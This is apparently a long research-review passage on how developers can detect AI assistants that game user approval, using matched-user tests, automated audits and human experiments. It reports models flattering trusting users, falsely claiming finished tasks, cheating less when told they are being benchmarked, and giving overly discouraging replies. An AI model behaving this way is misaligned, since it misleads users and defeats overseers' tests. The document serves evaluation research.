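Only covertness and harm in the process distinguish the honest assistant from the dishonest one. The other criteria depend on whether the user's mind changed or on the user's final state, which are the same for both assistants. The baselines could be used to distinguish them if the user's scores included a penalty for being misled, but users can include that penalty in a rating only if they find out they were misled.

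The baselines also disagree about the honest version. If the pain would soon have become unbearable, the user would later have wished they had gone earlier. Natural shifts give weight to that later wish, which counts in favour of persuasion. With counterfactual reward, the result depends on which harmless policy is used for comparison. The user may want to go if that policy hands them a leaflet on chest pain, but probably won't if it stays silent. Under the path-specific objective, the assistant would calculate as if the user still blamed indigestion, so it could gain by finding a less unpleasant clinic but not by correcting the mistake. If the user's mood were the only thing treated as delicate, the assistant could gain by correcting the mistake but not by causing fear.

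Much of the disagreement depends on why the user is reluctant. Correcting a mistake about indigestion seems like help, but wearing down someone who has made an informed decision to refuse treatment does not. The formal model combines beliefs and values in one cognitive state, so these criteria treat the two cases alike unless someone adds the distinction manually.

### A test that developers can run

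A workable test for manipulation is to compare two versions of an assistant, or one version before and after training, and check whether user approval rises while an independent measure of accuracy, outcomes or later endorsement falls. Independent here means that the assistant can't improve the measure just by winning the user over, and developers can often find a measure like this. The test doesn't require them to know the assistant's intent or how the user would have fared without the assistant, neither of which they can reliably observe.

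The shopping assistant trained on immediate feedback fails this test because customers became more satisfied while their choices got worse. A good teacher passes because students' approval and test scores rise together. In the study by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while accuracy barely changed, so a widening gap between approval and results deserves attention even when results don't get worse.

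The right measure is accuracy for factual questions and outcomes for practical advice. Only the person can judge matters such as tastes or values, so for these Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. They also suggest asking afterwards whether people approve of how they have changed. The later answer is weaker evidence because the system may have shaped it, as Alice's assistant shaped hers. A conflict between the two answers is a reason to investigate, though people also change their minds for good reasons.

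The test detects feedback gaming more broadly than manipulation. It would flag Meta's heart-trained model, whose approval rose as its helpfulness scores fell, although saying goodbye too often manipulates nobody. It also misses several kinds of manipulation:

- Selective truths can pass a check for accuracy, as with the plane crashes.
- Manipulation with a good outcome, like the invented death rate, passes if the developer measures only outcomes.
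- Manipulation that a model learned from human writing may be equally common in both versions, so a comparison shows no change.
- Influence that people come to endorse passes if later endorsement is the only measure.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people, such as the 2% of users who were gameable in the therapy simulation. Separate results for each group would reveal the harm, but only if the developer knew which trait to group users by.

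## Tests that vary the user and compare the model's behaviour

A developer who doesn't know which trait to group users by can only look for harm in the overall figures, where harm to a small group rarely shows up.

Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a model misleads 80% of them and nobody else. The overall rate of misleading answers is then 1.6% (0.02 × 0.8). A tester who draws 100 users at random has a 13% chance of drawing no gameable users (0.98¹⁰⁰). The tester needs 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one gameable user, and 186 for a 95% chance of seeing a misleading answer, since the model doesn't mislead a fifth of gameable users.

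One misleading answer among 186 would be weak evidence of targeting, because models make ordinary mistakes and graders misjudge answers. Suppose 1% of answers looked misleading before feedback training, regardless of who asked. Targeting would raise the overall rate to about 2.6%, and a tester would need about 1,100 conversations with the model from before training and another 1,100 with the model from after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise. If the tester knew which trait was targeted, 20 conversations with users who had it and 20 with users who didn't would be more than enough, because about 16 users in the first group would get a misleading answer and probably none in the second.

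### Matching the users

A matched-user test gives the model the same request from users who differ in one trait. The two versions of Mateo, the restaurant owner in the study by Williams and colleagues, were such a pair, written as an illustration. To measure differences in the model's behaviour, a developer would need many pairs and rules for comparing them.

The tester first chooses traits that the model could have seen in training and that might predict who approves of bad answers. Good candidates include trust in AI, loneliness, expertise, a stated opinion and the contents of the assistant's memory. A few traits that should make no difference, such as a favourite colour, are also worth adding, because one of the therapy models learned to use that one.

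The user's request must stay the same word for word, so the trait being varied has to appear elsewhere in the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) puts it in summaries of the user's past conversations. In some prompts, the summary describes a user who trusts AI uncritically, for example by having the assistant grade students' papers with no human review. In others, it describes a sceptic who asked about a sale and said they would verify the answer. The user then asks whether a delusional idea is true, such as whether the new streetlights are there to watch them. A good answer explains that the evidence doesn't support this, while a bad one calls the user's intuition "exceptionally perceptive" and offers a statistic about hidden cameras.

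Biddulph and Carroll rewarded a model for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users sound answers. Every trained version they examined agreed with at least 20% of the trusting users' delusions. Half of the users were trusting, so the result doesn't show whether a model could find a rare group, but the same prompts would work well as a test of other models.

Because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, the tester collects several for each user. Someone then has to remove phrases that give the user away, such as "since you like to double-check things", so that graders can score each answer without knowing which user or which version of the model it belongs to. Graders should score whether the claims are true, whether the answer mentions serious risks, and what it recommends, because the user's approval can't change these.

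Few testers can afford human graders for all of this. In Biddulph and Carroll's study, AI judges agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93%. Errors in 12% of cases would make an overall rate of 1.6% unreliable. They matter less in a matched comparison, because errors that affect both groups equally shrink any real difference between the groups but don't create a false one.

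A gap between two kinds of user doesn't show that feedback training caused it. The tester therefore runs the same pairs on a checkpoint from before that training. If b is the share of bad answers, the quantity of interest is

change in gap = (b_trusting − b_sceptical) after training − (b_trusting − b_sceptical) before training

If trusting users got bad answers 6% of the time before training and 30% after, while the rate for sceptics rose from 4% to 5%, the gap between the two groups grew from 2 percentage points to 25. Other parts of the training may also have changed the model, so the best comparison is with a copy that had the same training without the approval signal.

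Finally, the tester has to allow for the number of comparisons. With 20 independent traits and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one harmless trait will look suspicious. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of traits, giving 0.25%. Strong targeting is still easy to detect at that threshold. If there are ten pairs in which only one user got a bad answer, and it was the trusting user every time, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance is about 0.2%. A model that misleads 80% of trusting users would produce ten such pairs in about 13 attempts. Weaker targeting takes far more attempts to detect, and any trait that meets the threshold is worth testing again on new requests.

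### Tailoring and exploitation

Some differences between answers are good. A nurse and a teenager who ask about combining two medicines need different vocabulary, and an assistant may reasonably suggest that a lonely user call a friend. Graders should therefore score style separately from content, and the tester should ask whether the trait being varied changes what the right answer is. For example, a user's trust in AI doesn't change the effects of streetlights. A user's expertise may affect which treatments they can safely carry out, but it doesn't change the risks of the medicines.

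When that is hard to decide, the tester can give graders a description of the trusting user and both answers, without saying which user received which, and ask them to pick the answer that would serve that user better. The graders then do the same for the sceptic. If the model tailored its answers properly, each user's own answer should win or tie. If the graders prefer the sceptic's answer for both users, the model gave the trusting user a worse answer.

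The test also needs requests in which the user is right, or a model could get a perfect score by contradicting everyone. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. A test that counted only unwarranted agreement would have shown the improvement but not the increase in these responses.

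### Varying what the user can check

When users can't see an assistant's errors, every user is gameable, so there is no user trait to vary. The tester can instead keep the user and the event the same and change what the user can verify. In the booking setting of Williams and colleagues, the tool returns an error that the user can't see, which provides half of such a test. In the other half, the same error would appear on the user's screen, or the assistant would know that the airline emails every customer within a minute. Suppose a model admitted the failure 95% of the time when the user could check and 40% of the time when they couldn't. The 55-point gap would show how much its honesty depends on whether the user can check.

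Both rates matter, because a model that always claims success shows no gap between them. That pattern would suggest that overstated work reports like those Greenblatt described are a reflex, since a reflex should persist even when the user can check. The gap can also be small or even reversed for an innocent reason, because an assistant may not repeat an error already on the user's screen. Counting false claims of success avoids this problem. But it would miss the model that hid a failed ticket search by talking a festival-goer out of the ticket, so graders should also look for replies that steer the user away from what they asked for.

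Graders need to see the full record, which the user doesn't see. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes checking solutions by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's accounts of its work were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, but on closer inspection, the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported.

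The same post contains a simple inspection test. On a software task with an obvious way to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt opened by saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, that fell to 7%. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The test was a couple of days' work on one task, with no user to deceive, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of how assistants treat people.

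### Automated audits

Tests are easiest to match across users when they consist of a single request and answer, but some sycophancy appears only after several turns. For longer conversations, developers increasingly rely on automated auditing tools. A leading one is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses three language models: an auditor, a judge and the target, which is the model being tested. The auditor starts from a short description of a scenario and writes everything the target sees, including the user's messages and any tool results. The judge reads the finished conversation and scores it on qualities such as sycophancy and deception of the user.

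In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on every target model, for 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a much larger audit, with about 4,100 sessions per model drawn from about 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but more likely than recent models to lie when the system prompt included an instruction to do so and the harm seemed low.

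These scores are useful mainly for ranking models. Anthropic's judge scores every conversation on nearly every quality, whatever the subject, so the absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. They can also depend on the background material given to the auditor, which *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found can change the behaviour the auditor draws out.

An audit of 4,000 sessions can miss a model that exploits 2% of its users. If the auditor drew simulated users at random from the real population, about 80 of them would be the kind the model exploits. But the scenario list and the auditor's choices determine which users appear, so a trait that neither includes will be missing however many sessions there are. Anthropic also concedes that some behaviours are too rare to characterise in any feasible number of sessions, and calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

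An auditor could run matched pairs, but because it improvises, two conversations that begin identically soon diverge. The tester can script the user's later messages, which keeps the pair matched but can make the user seem to ignore the replies. Or the tester can let the auditor improvise and average the results over many repetitions. The latest version, Petri 3.0, makes either approach easier because testers can adjust the auditor and target separately. It also works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, which gives outsiders more reason to treat its results as neutral.

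How lifelike the audit is affects which faults it finds. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the auditor draft four versions of each move. A copy of the target criticised each draft twice for realism, and then chose the most lifelike. To measure the result, the researchers showed another copy of the target one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time:

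| Target | Ordinary audit picked as more realistic | Refined audit picked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refined audits were still easy to recognise, but the models behaved differently in them. When a sympathetic user pushed back once, both Claude models tended to validate the user instead of keeping to their own assessment. Opus 4.8 also reported actions it had not performed during long tasks. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that came after friendly conversation or in the middle of routine work, though it had refused in the ordinary audits, where the harm was stated openly. So blunt scenarios probably understate the faults that matter most for feedback gaming, at least in these Claude models. GPT-5.5 scored better in the refined audits, because its worst results had come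 mainly from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, that only blunt scenarios provoked.

The refined audits were more realistic but strayed further from the behaviour they were supposed to test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used a similar amount of computing on longer audits, with 235 turns rather than 30, the worst branches showed more misbehaviour but looked less realistic.

They also compared possible judges with human labels on 65 conversations. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the labels better than Petri's standard judge, which scores all qualities at once. But the labels concerned signs that the target had recognised the test, and the researchers kept the standard judge for misbehaviour, so the standard judge's accuracy on sycophancy is less certain.

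### How closely simulated users resemble people

In an audit, a language model also plays the person whose approval is at stake. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well models fill that role. They took 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer, and had 451 people play the customer instead. The people then rated the service. The researchers compared their behaviour and ratings with those of 31 simulators, using an index that averages six scores out of 100. The first column below shows how well different groups of people matched each other:

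| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information they give at once | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Success rate of the agent | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the service | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Simulated customers were too polite and too alike. They supplied all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and four models built for the purpose scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The human benchmark is also imperfect, because the participants were playing customers with scripted goals and had no money at stake.

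The ratings matter most for feedback gaming. Simulators rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the overall service by 18% of the scale. A tester who relied on such ratings would overestimate how much approval a mediocre answer wins, and could miss the dissatisfaction that gives a model an incentive to hide its mistakes. A simulated user who never objects also doesn't test whether the model gives in to pressure.

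Other studies also found that simulated users differ from real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, a model told to play a user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier shown one simulated and one real message could tell which was which 88% of the time. Asking the model for terser messages and giving it real examples changed the length, but the simulated conversations remained about as easy to detect. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they reproduced only part of the range of real behaviour and added some patterns that real users don't show.

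*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that a quick review can miss an overly narrow range of simulated users, because every conversation may look plausible on its own. The fault appears only when someone compares the whole set with real conversations, as the paper's framework does using 1,000 of them. For tests of targeted behaviour, a narrow range is the worst fault a simulator could have, because it leaves out the unusual users.

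These problems affect a matched-user test less than an overall score. If both simulated users are equally wordy and polite, those faults can't explain why the model treats them differently. The size of the gap may still be wrong for real people, who show loneliness or trust less clearly than simulated users do. Repeating a few pairs with messages from consenting users would show how much this difference matters.

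### Unknown traits and recognised tests

Testers can vary only the traits they have thought of, and traits may matter only in combination. Twenty traits make 190 possible pairs. Testers can partly get round these limits by collecting the worst conversations and then looking for what their users have in common. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing techniques on models with planted hidden behaviours, includes a tool suited to this. The tool runs Petri about 318 times per model and passes on only the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. Planting a behaviour is also a good way to find out what a matched-user test can catch. A developer could train a model to exploit one kind of user, give it to testers who don't know which kind, and measure how often they find out.

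Test prompts may also differ too much from the training data to trigger the behaviour the model learned. Williams and colleagues suspect this is why standard benchmarks did not detect their harmful models. They recommend checking answers to prompts like those used in training, which in practice only the developer can do. An outside tester would need the developer's prompts, or at least a description of what the assistant's memory usually contains. Even with such prompts, an AI judge may overlook subtler manipulation, as the veto judge did with bookings.

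Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. This doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, as cheema points out.

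*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in comparable decisions during real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false account made them worse. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured, so that result is compatible with the paper's findings.

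A model may guess the purpose of a matched-user test from the detail about the user that the test depends on. Anthropic distinguishes between careless cues, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, and cues that are part of the scenario. Testers can remove the careless ones. In Petri 2.0, rewriting scenarios and screening the auditor's messages cut openly voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47%. But a memory note that a user believes everything an AI tells them is part of the scenario, and a model that finds it suspicious may treat that user with special care. This could hide a difference in how the model normally treats the two users, so finding a difference is stronger evidence than finding none.

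Real material can make the rest of a test scenario more convincing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. When models compared an audit with a real interaction, they then judged the audit more realistic 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. A similar test of how a model treats its users would use real conversation histories and memory notes, edited so that only one trait of the user differs. Few people outside the company that runs the model could obtain these.

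## Experiments that measure how people change

A matched-user test can show that a model gives trusting users worse answers, but not whether those users believe the answers, act on them or later regret it. Only experiments with people can measure that. Simulated users are a poor substitute because they don't predict individual reactions well. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four language models without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o play each participant. On average, GPT-4o ranked the models much as people did. But when it read a person's conversations and guessed which model that person had liked best, it was right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

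### Policies, funds and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and published the results in March 2026. They separately measured how often the model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy).

Each participant did one of three tasks:

- In the policy task, they rated their support for a national policy from 0 to 100.
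- In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar local sum, between a safe fund and a risky one.
- In the health task, they chose between a stronger supplement and one with fewer risks.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Two groups discussed the question with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Hidden instructions told the model which position to argue for in both groups. They also told it to use manipulative techniques in one group and not to deceive people or invent information in the other. The third group read cards that favoured one side, so the experiment measures how the effect of a conversation differs from that of one-sided reading, not the model's total effect.

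Afterwards, participants made decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, invest an extra $1 in their chosen funds, or give up bonus money for a trial of their supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the group, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The percentages below come from the study's counts. The first three rows cover only people who started out on the opposite side from the model or the cards:

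| | Cards | Model told to persuade | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to the campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the largest effect in finance, where it also reinforced existing preferences. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the fund it promoted, 42% to 49% moved at least halfway to putting everything in that fund, compared with 17% of those who read cards. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and won more petition signatures (39% and 40%, against 34%), but the increase in donations could be due to chance.

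In the health task, the model without instructions to manipulate reinforced people's preferences less effectively than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stick closely to its script on health, and participants did find it repetitive. The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive.

Results in India differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health tasks. But these comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who read cards. They show that populations differ in how readily they change their minds or spend a bonus, not that the AI affects them differently.

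### More manipulation without more effect

An AI judge measured propensity by checking every reply in the policy task for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning a group of people. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a position to argue for, so the model sometimes manipulated people without being told to. The model told to manipulate used these techniques over three times as often, but it was not significantly more effective on any of the four policy outcomes.

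People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The study can't show that these techniques caused the differences, because a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. The researchers also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with ordinary people on only 57% of difficult ones.

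Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how much a model changes people. Simulated conversations could also distort the count. When a language model played the participant, the judge found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies from the model told to manipulate, about twice the rate with real people.

Participants' ratings were no better at revealing manipulation. On policy, they rated the manipulative version 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other version 4.25. In the health task, the manipulative version scored higher, at 3.16 against 2.71. People found it slightly less balanced on policy (3.50 against 3.70), but a thumbs-up button doesn't measure balance. Training on these ratings would have done almost nothing to discourage manipulation.

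The tasks had no correct answers, since the best fund depends on how much risk a person wants to take. The study can therefore show that people changed their minds, but not that they ended up wrong.

### Selecting replies that change minds

Political claims are easier to check. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told 19 models to persuade 76,977 UK adults, with each conversation about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

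The researchers tried two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. One was to train a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The other was to select replies using a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This is best-of-N selection for opinion change instead of approval.

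They also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which were thought to be the same size but had different post-training (the training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text):

| | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
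| Llama models with replies selected by the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

Without either method, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. Selection added only 0.63 points on average for proprietary models, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike.

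OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show whether training on approval caused the March version's lower accuracy. The March version is probably the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its April update.

Accuracy seems to have fallen because persuasive replies contained more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and selecting replies with the reward model added about one claim per conversation. The models and prompts that produced the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. The falsehoods themselves didn't seem to persuade people. A Llama model told to make up information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy was probably a by-product of selection, like the quirks in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, which spread because they appeared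 in the better answers.

One month after a single conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect on people's opinions remained. An immediate measurement therefore overstates the lasting change.

Giving the models information about each person added 0.43 points on average. This suggests that tailoring political arguments to individuals makes little difference for most people. This average doesn't rule out a large effect on a few, because an extra 20 points among 2% of users would raise it by only 0.4.

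### Testing feedback training itself

In both of these studies, researchers told the models to influence people. An experiment on feedback gaming would give the model no such goal. It could compare a model before and after approval training as follows:

1. A developer trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and keeps the earlier version. Ideally, the earlier version gets the same further training without the approval signal.
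2. Researchers randomly assign people to the earlier version, the later version or no AI. The people without AI can use ordinary reference material. Nobody using an assistant knows which version they have.
3. Participants work on questions that have known answers but are hard to check quickly, such as which of three phone contracts is cheapest for a given customer. They earn more if they choose well.
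4. Straight after the conversation, they rate the assistant with the same button that supplied the training signal. The researchers record their answers and choices.
5. Four weeks later, participants reread their conversation and rate it again. A random half first learn the correct answers.

Researchers need to measure accuracy and approval in the same conversations. Naveed and Fain measured them in different tasks, so they could not tell whether people would prefer the less accurate answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule while a chatbot gave feedback that confirmed or challenged their guesses. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could check whether each person had found it.

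Choices are worth recording because people appear to act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. People may exaggerate this when they report it themselves, but a choice that affects their pay is harder to misreport.

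The results below are invented to show what feedback gaming would look like:

| Invented results | No AI | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up straight after the conversation | – | 60% | 72% |
| Participants' answers that were correct | 58% | 70% | 62% |
| Chose the best deal | 50% | 61% | 53% |
| Thumbs-up four weeks later, knowing the correct answers | – | 58% | 45% |

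The main comparison is between the last two columns. Approval training raised immediate approval by 12 points, but participants gave fewer correct answers and made worse choices. Once they knew the correct answers, they also approved of the assistant less than people who had used the earlier version. A company that measured only immediate approval would release the worse assistant.

Users of the later version still gave more correct answers than people with no assistant (62% against 58%), so it remained useful. But it was harmful compared with the version the company already had.

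If approval and accuracy both rose, the training would have worked as intended. If approval rose and nothing else changed, people may have liked the new tone. If accuracy fell and approval didn't rise, the training might have damaged the model's abilities.

Even the pattern in the table could arise without feedback gaming if training made the model friendlier and, for an unrelated reason, less accurate. To check this, the researchers could compare approval among people who ended up with wrong answers and people who ended up with correct ones. Suppose approval rose from 40% to 65% in the first group, but only from 69% to 76% in the second. Approval would then have risen most among people left with wrong answers, which friendliness alone wouldn't explain. This evidence would be weaker than the main comparison, because training also changes which people end up with wrong answers.

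If people who had not learned the correct answers still approved of the later version after four weeks, while those who had learned them no longer did, the delay alone would not have exposed the errors.

An experiment would need only about 550 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 70% to 62%.

### What researchers have done so far

Meta's test of training on heart reactions had real users, random assignment and a measure of approval. Approval rose as helpfulness scores fell, but Meta did not record what users came to believe or do. Wen and colleagues checked outputs from before and after training against known answers, but their participants were evaluating the outputs, not relying on them. Liang and colleagues collected ratings after people learned how their choices had turned out, but did not wait weeks to do so.

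The *PRISM-X* experiment showed how training on real people's preferences changes both the model and how highly people rate it. Kirk and colleagues started with a small Llama model that Meta had already tuned on preferences. They trained it further on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 older models. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the same people compared the original model with the newly trained versions. On a 100-point scale, they rated a version trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points higher than the original, and a version that also adapted to each person 5.8 points higher.

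An AI grader scored the trained versions about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. They were also more inclined to act like a friend, and their answers were longer and more specific. By the study's estimates, the gain in specificity was associated with about 2.2 more points of approval, the gain in sycophancy with about 1.1 and the gain in friendliness with about 0.7. These are only associations, but they suggest that people rewarded useful detail more than flattery, and that training increased both.

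Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether the trained versions left people with more false beliefs, and they did not ask people for a later rating. Their model learned from answers that other models had written, so it had little opportunity to discover its own tricks. Training a model repeatedly on its own conversations, as Williams and colleagues did in simulations, might therefore change it more.

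Two large experiments show that researchers can track approval over several weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it act more or less like a friend. About 2,000 UK adults then each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people became sadder about parting from the model, especially if they had a friendly version, and the month of use did not measurably benefit their psychological or social health.

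So early ratings can overstate how much people will like an assistant later, and people can grow attached to something they enjoy less. A follow-up survey should therefore include separate questions on whether people like the assistant, want to keep using it and think it has done them good.

The three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared people using a sycophantic AI, people using a neutral one and people using no AI. People with the sycophantic AI consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. Feedback gaming would predict a difference in this direction, but the AI was sycophantic because of a prompt, not training.

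None of these experiments compares a model before and after approval training while also measuring people's accuracy, their choices and their ratings weeks later. A company with a chat assistant has both versions of the model and the users needed for such an experiment. An outside researcher could run a smaller one with an open model.

### Vulnerable people and rare harms

The experiment would be hardest to justify for the people who most need protection. Akbulut and colleagues reduced the risk by using fictitious products and correcting any false impressions at the end. But a rating four weeks later is only informative if some participants remain misled until then. The experiment could therefore only use questions where being wrong for a month does no harm, which rules out medication, self-harm and most other subjects of concern.

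Leaving out vulnerable people makes an experiment safer but may remove the users a model has learned to exploit. If 2% of users are gameable, a group of 550 people would contain about 11. If approval training caused half of them to answer a question wrongly that they would otherwise have got right, overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point, and detecting that would take about 33,000 people per group. Researchers could use fewer people by recruiting those with a suspected vulnerability, but they may suspect the wrong trait. In the three-week study of sycophantic AI, the effects were no stronger among people who had weaker social ties, were more agreeable or had trusted AI more beforehand.

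Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later. If people who regret using an assistant are less likely to answer, later ratings will look too favourable. Researchers can adjust for this statistically, but only by making assumptions about the people who left.

Most of the experiments described here paid participants to talk for as long as the task required, often about a subject someone else chose, and to rate every conversation. Ordinary users can leave when they like and rarely press a feedback button, so ratings from an experiment may differ from the approval signal a company would train on. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning its own users to the experimental conditions, but it would need their informed consent to an experiment that might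 mislead them.

### Manipulation from a prompt and from training

In some experiments, including those by Akbulut and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, researchers prompt a model to be manipulative or sycophantic. These experiments show how people respond to behaviour the researchers chose, but training might never produce that behaviour, or might produce something more effective. A model told to manipulate people uses familiar techniques, such as appeals to fear, which may put them off. Training on approval would tend to keep only behaviour that people like.

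Akbulut and colleagues told their models to argue for a fixed position, whether or not the participant already agreed with it. A model trained on approval can have a different aim. It usually has little to gain from changing a user's mind, because agreeing is an easier way to win approval. The most relevant result in the DeepMind study may therefore be how strongly the model reinforced people's existing financial preferences. An approval-trained model could likewise strengthen every user's existing views. A survey that reported only the average opinion might miss this, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Researchers should therefore measure how far each person moves from their own starting point.

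## Detecting it in the training signal and in the model's reasoning

An experiment that follows people for weeks may finish after the model is in use. The model's developer can look for feedback gaming earlier, because it has the ratings, the rated conversations and the model's weights.

### Comparing approval with quality during training

The simplest check is to compare approval with an independent measure of quality throughout training, not just before and after it. At regular intervals, the developer has the current model answer a fixed set of prompts, then plots the reward and quality of its answers. The point where the two curves separate shows roughly when the model started to earn reward for something other than better work.

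The developer must keep the quality measure out of training and, as far as possible, avoid using it to choose between versions of the model. Otherwise the model will start to exploit that measure's flaws too.

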